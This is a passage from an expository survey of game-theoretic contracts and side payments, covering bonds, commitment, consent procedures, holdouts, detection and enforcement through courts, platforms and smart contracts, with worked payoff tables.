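With three or more players, contracts can support far more outcomes. Suppose that in Public Goods, player A promises to pay B and C 100 each if A keeps the unit. If B were the only other player, B could cancel the promise by offering to return the 100. With C involved, A would owe 200, so B would have to pay A 200 to cancel the debt and would receive only 100 of it. A's promise therefore works as a bond that makes keeping the unit too expensive and that no other player can afford to undo alone.

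Bonds alone are not enough, because a player who posted none could free-ride on those who did. The proof therefore adds a threat that if someone fails to make the expected offer, the others will play an equilibrium of the base game. Jackson and Wilkie show that bonds and this threat together support any outcome that is at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium (Theorem 5 in the published article and Theorem 6 in the 2002 draft). In Public Goods, full contribution is better for everyone than the base-game equilibrium, so they can support it too.

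Cooperation is not guaranteed, however. With three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the base game survives (Theorem 4), so all three may still keep their units. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, mutual defection does not survive because it yields less than the solo payoff.

Two players can use the three-player result by adding a dummy player, who has no action to choose and no stake in the game apart from the payments. Row and Column can then promise money to this third party as well as to each other. This works like a deposit in escrow, and it makes the payoffs of 2 and 2 supportable even in the two-donor game.

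All this assumes that players change their offers one at a time. If B and C can act together, they can return A's 200 at no net cost, since they receive it. Jackson and Wilkie note that any coalition of all players but one could undo the remaining player's promises in this way. The original conflict then returns between coalitions, and in many games the amounts they could secure would again add up to more than the best outcome is worth. A bondholder for two players is therefore useful only if neither can strike a separate deal with it.

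### Promises that work as threats

Offers can also do harm in games where players could do well without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* gives an asymmetric version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

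Welfare is highest, at 3, when Row swerves and Column goes straight, and this is already an equilibrium. Row would prefer the reverse and can bring it about by promising to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. The payoffs in that outcome become −19 for Row and 22 for Column. Going straight is now dominant for Row, who gets 2 instead of 0 if Column swerves, and −10 instead of −19 if Column goes straight. Column therefore swerves, and Row never has to pay the 20. Row gains 1, Column loses 2, and welfare falls from 3 to 2.

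Column can make the mirror-image promise, to pay Row 20 if Column swerves and Row goes straight. If both drivers made these promises, going straight would be dominant for both, and they would crash. This is not an equilibrium, because either driver would do better to promise nothing and swerve. No other pair of fixed offers is an equilibrium either, because each driver would have to get at least their solo payoff of 2, and no outcome gives the two drivers more than 3 in total.

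The remedies in the literature generally require consent. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* proposes small, capped promises over many rounds, which continue only while everyone agrees. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that negotiated contracts are efficient with two players but can be inefficient with more if players may stay out of the negotiations.

A simpler solution might be to change the order of the offers. Jackson and Wilkie argued that timing matters little as long as players can respond to one another, because each can still insist on at least the modified solo payoff. *Alternate contracts for side payments* later qualified this, finding that two players who take turns making binding offers achieve more of a certain type of efficiency than players who make them simultaneously.

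Order matters even more when one player has private information. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies an informed adviser and a person who acts on the advice, such as a shopkeeper who will learn whether a product is defective and a customer deciding whether to buy it. Before the shopkeeper learns the product's condition, either player can promise payments, such as a refund guarantee, that depend on the customer's choice and on the product's condition, which is verified later. The players can also promise to destroy money instead of transferring it.

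Geffner shows that if both sides commit at once, welfare can fall below its level in every equilibrium without payments. If the adviser commits first, even the worst equilibrium is at least as good as the best decision that ignores the advice, but in some games the best equilibrium is no better than that. If the person receiving the advice commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but the worst equilibrium can have lower welfare than any in the original game. A designer therefore has to choose between limiting how bad the worst equilibrium can be and ensuring that an efficient one exists.

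### A leader who commits to an action and to payments

In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let only one player make commitments. This leader announces an action and a list of payments, and the other players observe both before acting. Employers do something similar when they set company policy and bonuses.

With one follower, the leader's best commitment is easy to find. Suppose the leader commits to action a and wants the follower to choose b. The leader must make up the difference between the follower's best available payoff and the payoff from b. After paying this, the leader ends with

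u₁(a, b) − [maxᵦ′ u₂(a, b′) − u₂(a, b)],

where b′ ranges over all the follower's actions. The leader calculates this for every outcome and picks the largest result. For the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, the calculation gives:

| Leader, follower | Leader's base payoff | Payment needed | Leader ends with | Follower ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
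| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The leader does best by defecting and paying the follower 1 to cooperate. The model assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers; otherwise, the leader would have to pay slightly more. The payment raises welfare from 2 to 3, whereas committing to an action without payments did not raise it in this game. Welfare is still below 4, and the follower is no better off than under mutual defection.

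The leader's payoff of 2 is also the solo payoff. A player who can only make offers can still commit to an action by promising to make a ruinous payment if they choose any other, as Row does in Chicken. The formula also gives the solo payoffs of 3 in the two-donor game and 16 for the trustee in the Trust Game.

Leaders may gain more by committing to a random mixture of actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a game in which the leader chooses the row:

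| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader commits to playing Top one third of the time and Bottom two thirds, and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three actions then yields 2/3 on average. The follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by choosing Left, which gives the leader an average of 1/3. Neither the mixture nor payments alone could raise the leader's payoff above 0. The mixture makes Middle less attractive, and the payment offsets Right's advantage over Left.

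A leader who faces one follower and can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because the leader can commit to the equilibrium strategy and promise no payments. A leader who commits to a single action can do worse. In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A leader who wants a match but must announce heads or tails first always loses 1, and promising payments doesn't help. Without the commitment, both players would choose at random and break even on average.

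Finding the best commitment becomes much harder when the followers also have to anticipate one another or have preferences the leader cannot see. In the table below, "fast" means that Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the game.

| Setting | Leader commits to one action | Leader commits to a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | fast | fast |
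| Two followers, who then act simultaneously | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Three players, who commit in turn | fast | NP-hard |
| Any number of followers, to whom the leader sends private recommendations | fast | fast |
| One follower with private preferences | NP-hard under a standard assumption | NP-hard under a standard assumption |

When two followers act simultaneously, the problem is hard even if the leader has only one possible action, because it is hard to find the equilibrium between the followers that is best for the leader. When three players commit to single actions in turn, the leader's best plan may include a threat against the second player. The leader promises to pay the third player a very large sum if the second player departs from the plan and the third player responds with whichever action hurts the second player most. The leader never has to pay this sum, just as Row never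 has to pay the 20 in Chicken.

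## Contracts that take effect only with everyone's consent

In Chicken, Row gained by promising Column 20 in an outcome that the promise then ruled out. Column lost 2 and could not refuse. A consent contract takes effect only if the players it binds accept it, so Column could reject that promise. A consent contract can also make each player's promise depend on the other's. In the two-donor game, Row could replace its own promise and still keep Column's promise of 2. If a single contract contains both promises, Row must accept both or forgo the contract.

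Consent procedures differ in who writes the contract and what happens if a player refuses it. Both affect how much welfare the players achieve and how it is divided among them.

### One player proposes and anyone may refuse

In the simplest procedure, one player proposes a contract and all players vote on it simultaneously. If anyone refuses, the contract is void and everyone plays the base game. Christoffersen and colleagues analyze this procedure in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the preprint of *Get It in Writing*. Their theorem is that every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes welfare, as long as the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. This is much stronger than saying that a welfare-maximizing equilibrium exists, because it would rule out equilibria with lower welfare.

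The argument is easiest to follow from the last stage backward. Once a contract is in force, large enough transfers can make any chosen plan of action each player's best one, and one-off payments for signing can divide the proceeds in any way. At the vote, let dⱼ be what player j would get if the contract failed. Player j accepts a contract that gives more than dⱼ and refuses one that gives less. The proposer therefore has to leave each other player at least dⱼ and keeps the rest. If W* is the highest welfare in the game, then

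proposer's payoff = welfare − what the others get ≤ W* − Σⱼ dⱼ.

The proposer can reach this limit only with a contract that maximizes welfare and leaves every other player with exactly dⱼ. So a purely selfish proposer wants welfare to be as large as possible.

A player who gets exactly dⱼ is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If that player would refuse, the proposer could add 0.01 to win the vote, but 0.005 or any smaller positive amount would also win it, so no proposal would be best. In equilibrium, indifferent players must therefore accept, and the proposer takes the whole gain.

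In Public Goods, player A could propose the earlier contract, with its payments of 0.3, and add a signing fee of 0.5 from B and from C. Everyone would contribute. B and C would each get 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is what they get without a contract, and A would get 2.5. The same calculation for all four games gives:

| Game | Each player without a contract | Proposer | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
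| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Public Goods | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Trust Game | 4 | 16 | 4 |

In the Trust Game, the procedure works whether the investor or the trustee proposes. Under unilateral offers only the trustee could get close to 16, but an investor who writes the contract can require the trustee to pay 6 of their 10. The procedure also works in the two-donor game, where no fixed pair of unilateral offers was an equilibrium. Row would propose that both contribute and that Column pay Row 2, which leaves Row with 4 and Column with 0.

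These divisions are harsh, but the players can easily remedy this if they can agree to draw lots for the right to propose. With equal chances, the average payoffs are 2, 1.5, 5 and 10, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation without payments.

If the base game has several equilibria, the division also depends on what the players expect after a refusal. In Chicken, they might expect Row to go straight and Column to swerve, for payoffs of 2 and 0. Row can then offer to swerve in return for the 2 that Column would gain, and ends with 3. If they instead expect Row to swerve even without a contract, welfare is already at its maximum of 3, so Row has no improvement to offer in return for a payment.

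### When everyone refuses

The argument assumes that players vote as if their own vote decided the matter, which may not be true when votes are simultaneous. Suppose A proposes a milder contract in Public Goods, with a fee of 0.4, that would give B and C 1.1 each, but B and C plan to refuse every proposal. If B alone switches to accepting, C's refusal still voids the contract, so B gets 1 either way. The same is true for C, so this is a subgame perfect equilibrium, with welfare of 3 instead of 4.5.

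This is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* covers voters who are indifferent about the contract, but B and C like the contract and are indifferent only about their votes.

One fix is to have B vote first and let C see the result. Once B has accepted, C's vote is decisive, and C accepts because C prefers 1.1 to 1. B can foresee this, so B accepts too. Another fix is to assume that nobody casts a weakly dominated vote. This rules out B's refusal, because refusing a contract worth 1.1 never brings B more than accepting it and sometimes brings less. With only two players, the problem disappears if proposing a contract counts as accepting it, because Column then casts the only vote.

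The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), again states the result for all subgame perfect equilibria, with agents who voluntarily agree to the transfers. That can be true only if the procedure rules out mutual refusal, as voting in turn would. The paper adds that even when the set of contracts is limited and agents see only part of what happens, a richer set leads to higher welfare. This fits the logic above, since a proposer who keeps whatever is left over will use a better contract when one is available.

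The result also requires a single proposer, and the 2022 preprint gives an example in which it fails with several. If no single player keeps everything left after paying the others, none has a selfish reason to make the total as large as possible.

### Everyone proposes and everyone votes

Tewolde and colleagues nevertheless let every player propose a contract. A vote then picks one for the players to accept or refuse, because they might each back a different contract if they had to choose among several similar ones.

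Their Theorem 1 combines the all-purpose contract described earlier, including its payments of M, with a plan that gets the players to sign it. In this plan, everyone proposes this contract, approves and accepts no other, and plays a particular base-game equilibrium if it fails.

To check the plan, start again from the end. With the contract in force, playing one's part is strictly dominant. When the players decide whether to accept it, each expects the others to do so, and refusing would mean falling back to an equilibrium that everyone likes less. Proposing or approving a different contract is pointless because the others would refuse it. (The written proof leaves a small gap. If the players somehow accepted a different contract, the base-game equilibrium might no longer be an equilibrium under it. They can play any equilibrium of the changed game instead, and the rest of the argument is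 unaffected.)

This theorem guarantees less than the previous one. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each seller does better when both ask 3 than when both ask 2, so they could settle on a contract for a price of 3 and refuse any contract for 5. They could also refuse every contract and defect, as before.

The good equilibrium and the bad one both depend on the fact that neither player can put a contract into effect alone. Suppose Row proposes a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma that gives Row 2.5 and Column 1.5. Both would prefer it to mutual defection, but in equilibrium both refuse it, and one player's acceptance would not be enough to change the outcome. This sustains the equal division, but it can sustain an unequal one too. If both players expect a contract that gives Row 2.9 and Column 1.1, and refuse everything else, that is also an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues describe a related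 trade-off, in which some contract designs exclude low welfare but tend to divide the welfare unequally.

Theorem 1 also requires the target outcome to be better for everyone before any payments. Tewolde and colleagues give a game that fails this condition. Row can take 1 and leave Column with nothing, or take 0 and let Column have 10. Without a contract, Row takes the 1. If Column promises to pay Row 5 for taking 0, both can end with 5. The target outcome makes Row worse off without the payment, so the contract must include a payment that Column actually makes.

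An older paper, *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada 2003), covers such cases. Players simultaneously announce which payments they will make and which they will accept. In the first version of the model, a player's acceptance can depend on the outcome of the game but not on what the others have promised. This kind of consent is too weak. Yamada uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 4, a lone cooperator gets −1, and mutual defection gives 0.

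If some set of promises supported mutual cooperation there, the payoffs would add up to 4, so at least one player, say Row, would get no more than 2. Row would gain by defecting unless Row had promised to pay for it, so Row must have made that promise and Column must have agreed to accept the payment. Column agreed without being able to check the amount, so Row can change the promise to 1.5 and also refuse all money from Column. If Row then defects, Column gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so Column cooperates and Row ends with 2.5.

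In the second version, acceptance can depend on everything the others have promised, and promises can lapse unless every player accepts. If Row changes its promise, Column's acceptance no longer holds, and both return to the base game. Yamada proves that such contracts can support any welfare-maximizing outcome, for any number of players, with any division that gives each player at least what they would get in some equilibrium of the base game. With two players, acceptance only needs to depend on the other player's promises, if players don't randomize in the base-game equilibrium.

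Yamada's result holds even if no player may promise more than they earn in the outcome concerned, as long as the agreed payoffs are not negative. Players who can make their consent depend on the whole deal therefore don't need the huge sums used in some of the earlier constructions, such as the 100 that player A promised B and C as a bond.

### Commitment in small steps

This approach works only if every promise requires everyone's consent. If Row can still deposit money with a bank on terms it sets alone, it can use the bank to change the game even when Column refuses the joint contract. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* therefore examines what players can achieve when promises bind immediately but must be small.

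The example that runs through the argument is this game:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Row plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Column does better with A whatever Row does, and Row's best reply is A, so both get 0. Welfare would be 7 if both played B, but Row would have to compensate Column for playing B.

With unlimited unilateral offers, Row has no reason to be generous. Row can promise Column 3 if both play A, which makes B dominant for Row. Column then gets −2 from playing A or −3 from playing B, so a promise of slightly more than 1 is enough to make Column play B as well. Row keeps almost 9, and Column ends with about −2, which is less than Column would get if Row couldn't promise anything.

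The paper's benchmark is a right of rollback. After the promises, each player votes to keep them all or cancel them all, and one vote to cancel is enough. The players can then reach payoffs of 4 and 3. Row promises 6 to Column if both play B, and both vote to keep the promise. If Row promises anything else, both vote to cancel and play A. More generally, rollback can support any division of the highest welfare that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the base game does.

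This result again depends on both players refusing. If Row promised only 4, Column would get 1 by accepting, which is better than 0. But Row also plans to cancel, so Column's vote makes no difference, and Column loses nothing by insisting on 6.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* treats rollback as unrealistic because it lets players cancel other people's binding contracts. Its alternative has four steps:

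1. Each player promises payments for each outcome. No player's promises for any one outcome may add up to more than a cap, δ. A player can promise to pay another player or to burn the money, so that nobody gets it.
2. The promises become public and change the payoffs of the game.
3. Everyone votes on whether to hold another round, which needs unanimous consent.
4. When someone votes to stop, the players choose their actions. All the promises made so far remain binding.

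So a player can prevent further promises but cannot undo old ones. With a cap of 1, Row reaches the same division by promising Column another 1 for the outcome in which both play B, six times in a row:

| Payments promised so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's payoff if both play B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Column's payoff if both play B | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

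After the sixth payment, they stop and play B. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop, and both play A.

That threat is credible in the technical sense because A remains an equilibrium throughout. Each player gets 0 when both play A and −2 by switching alone. In one round, Row can lower its own payoff from A by at most 1, to −1, which is still better than −2. Row therefore can no longer make B dominant in one move, and Column will not agree to a second one. The paper uses the term "punishment equilibrium" for an equilibrium that survives in this way and gives everyone less than the plan does. It compares the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is exposed to a sudden attack.

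The threat to go back to A is less convincing if the players can talk again after a breach. Suppose Row stops after four payments, when playing B would give Row 6 and Column 1. Both players now prefer B to A, and B is also an equilibrium. Row loses by stopping early only if both players go back to A anyway. If Row expects Column to settle for 1, Row has no reason to make the last two payments. Subgame perfection does not rule out such threats, since it requires only that no player gain by deviating alone.

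### What the staged procedure can and cannot reach

The main theorem (Theorem 2) generalizes the example to any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. If a division of the game's highest welfare gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, then for some cap δ the staged procedure has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. Apart from degenerate cases, players can thus do as well as with rollback, even though nobody can cancel a promise.

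Non-degeneracy ensures that one round of small promises cannot destroy the starting equilibrium. It has two parts. First, any action a player doesn't use in the equilibrium must be strictly worse than the ones they do use. Second, if players randomize, the equations that make them indifferent between their actions must have a unique solution, which changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. (Formally, the equations' Jacobian determinant must be nonzero.) If nobody randomizes, the second part holds automatically, so the condition requires only that every player would strictly lose by changing their action alone.

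All four social dilemmas satisfy this condition. A player who is the only one to deviate from the bad equilibrium loses 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.5 in Public Goods and 2 in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, the investor loses 4 and the trustee loses 2.

Here is a game in which the condition fails:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
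| Row plays B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Row plays C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium with payoffs of 5 and 5, and both playing C would give 6 and 6. But a player who switches alone from A to B still gets 5. Row can break this tie in the first round, however small the cap is, by promising to burn δ if both play A and to pay Column δ if Row plays A and Column plays B. B is then dominant for Row, who gets 5 instead of 5 − δ when Column plays A. Column's best reply to B is B, and the payoffs are 9 and 2.

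Column could try to prevent this by promising Row δ, in the same round, if both play A. That restores Row's tie, but when Row plays A, Column now gets 5 − δ from A and 5 + δ from B, and B becomes dominant for Column instead. Row gets 9 in either case. No division of the 12 available from C can give Row 9 and still leave Column with 5, so Row prefers to disrupt the process, and Column ends up worse off than if nobody could promise anything.

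If A gave each player 5.5 instead of 5, the plan would work with any cap below 0.25. In each round, the players would burn a little of every payoff except those for both playing A or both playing C, until C became an equilibrium. A single round could no longer close the gap of 0.5 between A and B. Exact ties are rare in games with arbitrary payoffs, but near-ties still matter because a smaller gap requires a smaller cap and more rounds.

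Burning money is enough when the target outcome is already better for everyone, which is the subject of Theorem 3. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cap of 0.25. In every round, each player promises to burn another 0.25 if they defect while the other cooperates. After four rounds, a lone defector's payoff has fallen from 3 to 2, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A fifth round gives:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
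|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1.75 |
| Row defects | 1.75, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nobody burns anything if both players cooperate. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, which the procedure needs so that players can punish anyone who breaks off negotiations early. The 1.5 transfer from the first section made cooperation dominant, which removed this punishment. Making cooperation dominant therefore conflicts to some extent with keeping a credible punishment during negotiations.

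The process could require too many rounds to be practical. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of players, the largest payoff and the largest number of actions, and it doubles when the cap halves. The proof shows that a small enough cap exists but gives no practical formula for it. A few thousand rounds might not be a problem for two companies that use software to exchange the promises, but they would be for people around a table.

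The theorem also doesn't predict that players will follow the plan. All of them could vote to stop in the first round, and then no single player could keep the process going. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* accepts that cooperation isn't guaranteed but argues that the damage is limited, because any player can stop the process after the first small promises, when the game is still close to the original. It suggests dividing the gain by a default rule, such as an equal split. That seems sensible, but the players still have to agree on the default, and a player who expects more under another rule has a reason to hold out for that rule.

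Having players take turns making offers solves a narrower problem. *Alternate contracts for side payments* studies two-player games that already have an efficient equilibrium, and identifies the equilibria that survive when the players alternately make binding offers. This helps in a game like Chicken, where offers can overturn a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium without offers, so turn-taking cannot preserve it.

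### Players who stay out

So far, contracts have needed every player's consent, so one refusal has stopped the contract for all. In many real negotiations, the others can go ahead without the player who refuses. A player may then do best by staying out and benefiting from the contract the others make. Economists call this the holdout problem.

The original Public Goods game barely shows it, because two contributors get only 1 each, no more than if nobody contributes. Let the pool double instead of growing by half. Each unit now returns two thirds of a unit to every player, and keeping it is still dominant. If the signers of a contract all contribute and everyone else keeps their unit, the payoffs are:

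| Number of signers | Each signer | Each player outside | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1.33 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Three | 2 | – | 6 |

If A stays out, B and C still gain by signing with each other. A then gets 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by joining. B and C have no reason to leave, since a lone signer would not contribute and everyone would get 1. So the likely result is a contract between two players, with total welfare of 5 instead of the 6 they would reach if all three signed.

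B and C could offer A a larger share for joining, but B and C could each demand the same. Three players who each insist on 2.33 want 7 in total, and the contract has only 6 to distribute. Unilateral offers failed in the two-donor game for the same reason.

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (2000) argued that economists had not taken the word "voluntary" seriously enough. In their model, people first decide separately whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain. Suppose a project costs 1.5 and is worth 1 to each of three people, whether they pay or not. If two take part, they build it, pay 0.75 each and gain 0.25 each. Everyone would rather be the third person, who pays nothing and gains 1.

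If the three have no way to settle who takes which role, each may join with some probability p. Joining is worth 0.25 if exactly one of the others joins, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If both others join, the project would go ahead anyway, and joining just costs a third of 1.5, or 0.5. This happens with probability p². A player is indifferent when

2p(1 − p) × 0.25 = p² × 0.5,

so p is one half. At least two of the three then join half the time, and the project fails in the other half, even though it would create twice what it costs. With six people instead of three, the project would be worth four times its cost. Yet each person joins with a probability of only about 18 percent, and the project goes ahead about 28 percent of the time.

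Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient equilibrium was fragile even when the cost of taking part was very small. Paltseva and Ellingsen's efficient result for two players is consistent with this. If one of two players stays out, the other has nobody to sign with, so the player who stayed out has no contract to profit from.

A contract can be made void unless everyone signs. In the doubled Public Goods game, A would then get 2 by signing and 1 by refusing, and so would sign. The veto procedure assumes that A faces this choice. But if A refuses, B and C can sign a new contract between themselves, which gives them 1.33 each instead of the 1 each they get with no contract. If A expects them to do this, the unanimity clause is an empty threat. The clause works if B and C can commit in advance to sign nothing without A, or if a smaller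 contract would gain them nothing, as in the original Public Goods game.

Requiring everyone's signature lets one mistake or one stubborn player block the deal. If each player independently accepts a good contract 95 percent of the time, three players all accept it 86 percent of the time, but ten do so only 60 percent of the time. Treaties often set a lower threshold for this reason. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialized countries to account for 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and it took effect without the United States.

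Where it is possible, excluding non-signers from the benefits works better than requiring everyone's consent. If only signers share the doubled pool, two signers get 2 each and the player outside gets 1. A then wants to sign regardless of what B and C would do without A, so the contract doesn't need everyone's consent. A club or a paid service can exclude people who don't sign, but countries trying to limit climate change can't stop a country that doesn't sign from benefiting from their cuts.

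## Observing the outcome and enforcing the payment

The contracts so far have worked because somebody could see what each player did, debtors paid what they owed, and a unit of money mattered as much to the payer as to the receiver. If any of these assumptions fails, self-interested players may sign the same contract and still defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 1.5 transfer, for example, defecting brings a player an extra 1, so the transfer deters defection only if a defector expects to lose more than 1 by it.

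### When defection goes unnoticed

If nobody can tell whether Column cooperated, no payment can depend on it. Column then pays or receives the same amount either way, still gains 1 by defecting, and defects.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* deals with hidden actions through a condition called detectable deviations. Roughly, if a player departs from the agreed plan, the evidence available to the contract must differ from what it would have been had everyone complied. The evidence doesn't have to reveal everything. For example, a catch limit can work with scales at the harbor and no cameras on the boats, provided the boats can't land fish anywhere else.

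Detection is often a matter of chance. Suppose a defection comes to light with probability q, and a player caught defecting owes the other an amount p. A defector then expects to pay qp. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3 − qp on average and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields qp on average and defecting yields 1, because the two expected debts cancel. Cooperating is better in both cases if

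p > 1/q.

| Chance of detection (q) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment must exceed | 1 | 1.11 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

The 1.5 transfer therefore works only if q is above two thirds. If q is 0.5, a defector expects to pay 0.75, so defecting against a cooperator yields 2.25 on average, and defection is dominant again.

Evidence can also wrongly implicate a cooperator. If this happens with probability f, defecting raises the expected payment by only (q − f)p, so p must exceed 1/(q − f). With q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the threshold is 1.25. Two cooperators still average 2 each, because each is as likely to receive a mistaken payment as to make one. But if the errors are independent, exactly one of them pays in 18 percent of games, ending with about 0.75 while the other gets about 3.25. Players who dislike risk may refuse to sign such a contract. As f approaches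 q, the evidence becomes less useful for distinguishing defectors from cooperators, and the required payment grows without limit.

Better evidence costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that pay AI providers for text according to its quality. Noisy evaluation raises the expected payments, but more detailed evaluation can cost more than it saves. Under the paper's contracts, the organization starts with a coarse check and adds a detailed one only if the first gives certain results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could save money by inspecting one game in three at random, as long as the payment was above 3.

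Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, find that even a small cost of writing terms makes the best contract coarse, with a finite number of cases even though the possibilities form a continuum. A carefully written contract may therefore have few cases.

With three or more players, it may be clear that somebody defected but not who. Suppose the players in Public Goods can see the size of the pool but not who contributed. A player gains 0.5 by keeping a unit, so to deter this, the contract would have to make each player lose at least 0.5 in transfers whenever the pool was one unit short. The three would have to lose at least 1.5 in total, but transfers among them always add up to zero, so no such contract can make full contribution an equilibrium. The players could instead forfeit the money to an outsider, such as the bondholder described earlier, but then the two contributors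 would also lose money when the third player defected.

### When the payer has too little money

A promise deters a player only up to the amount that others can collect. If Column promises 1.5 but has only 0.6, defecting against a cooperator yields 2.4, which is more than the 2 from cooperating. Raising the promise to 15 would not change these payoffs.

How much Column can pay depends partly on the game. If the 3 that a defector earns is money in an account that others can seize, Column can always pay 1.5. If it is saved effort, or if Column can spend it before anyone notices, the payment can only come from Column's other assets.

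Poor detection makes this problem worse. If others can collect at most w from a player, and q is the chance of detection, deterrence requires qw > 1. When w is 5, a 25 percent chance of detection deters the player but a 10 percent chance does not, whatever penalty the contract sets.

Deposits help enforce the payment. Before play, each player puts 1.5 into escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the terms allow its release. The contract takes effect only once both deposits have arrived, so neither player is bound alone. If both cooperate or both defect, they get their deposits back. A lone defector's deposit goes to the other player.

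The players cannot use that money in the meantime. In the long game from the second section, where the limit on transfers was 100, each agent might have to deposit as much as it could earn in the whole game. This would exclude many agents that intended to cooperate.

On the other hand, requiring deposits can block harmful promises. In Chicken, Row's promise to pay Column 20 made swerving worse for Row than a crash. A promise must exceed 11 to have this effect, so Row cannot make this threat if it has only 10 and must deposit whatever it promises.

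### Courts, platforms and programs

Suppose Column has the money and everyone knows that Column defected, but nobody can make Column pay. Column keeps the full 3. Row expects this, so the contract has no effect and both defect.

Jackson and Wilkie assume that offers are legally enforceable and that a third party such as a court can observe the actions. Courts have clear advantages because they can go after assets that a debtor never deposited and deal with events that the parties failed to foresee. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?* points out that a contract can be enforceable even if it doesn't cover every possible future.

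But going to court is slow and expensive. If Row has to spend 1 on suing and can't recover it, a claim for 1.5 is worth only 0.5 to Row. Column can defect, offer to settle for slightly more than 0.5, and keep almost 2.5. To deter Column, the contractual payment would have to exceed 2. If suing costs more than the amount claimed, Row's threat to sue isn't credible.

Courts in common-law countries can refuse to enforce a payment that they consider a penalty, broadly one out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Column's defection lowers Row's payoff by 2, but with a detection rate of 10 percent, the payment has to exceed 10 to deter it. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a payment that large.

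A platform that holds both players' accounts can move 1.5 from one to the other almost immediately, and it can ban players who cheat. This is probably the cheapest way to enforce small, frequent deals. But both players depend on the operator's records and honesty, and the operator can't seize money held elsewhere.

The third option is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program can hold deposits and pay them out by rule, and its creator can't stop it once it is running unless the code allows this. The players don't need to trust an escrow company. But the program can use only the data on the ledger. If the contract is about emissions or the quality of a translation, someone still has to report the facts, so automatic payment doesn't raise q. Errors in the code are another risk, because anyone who finds one may be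 able to take the deposits, and there is often no way to reverse the payment.

### How programmable contracts change the game

Players can deploy programs to make their moves as well as to hold money, provided the moves also take place on a blockchain. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model deploying a program that makes moves as a "cut", in which a player removes some of their own future options before play begins.

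A cut can make an empty threat credible. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player can keep a coin or give it to a second player, who can then destroy them both. The first player normally keeps the coin, because the second has no reason to carry out the threat. But if the second player can first deploy a program that destroys them both unless the second player receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

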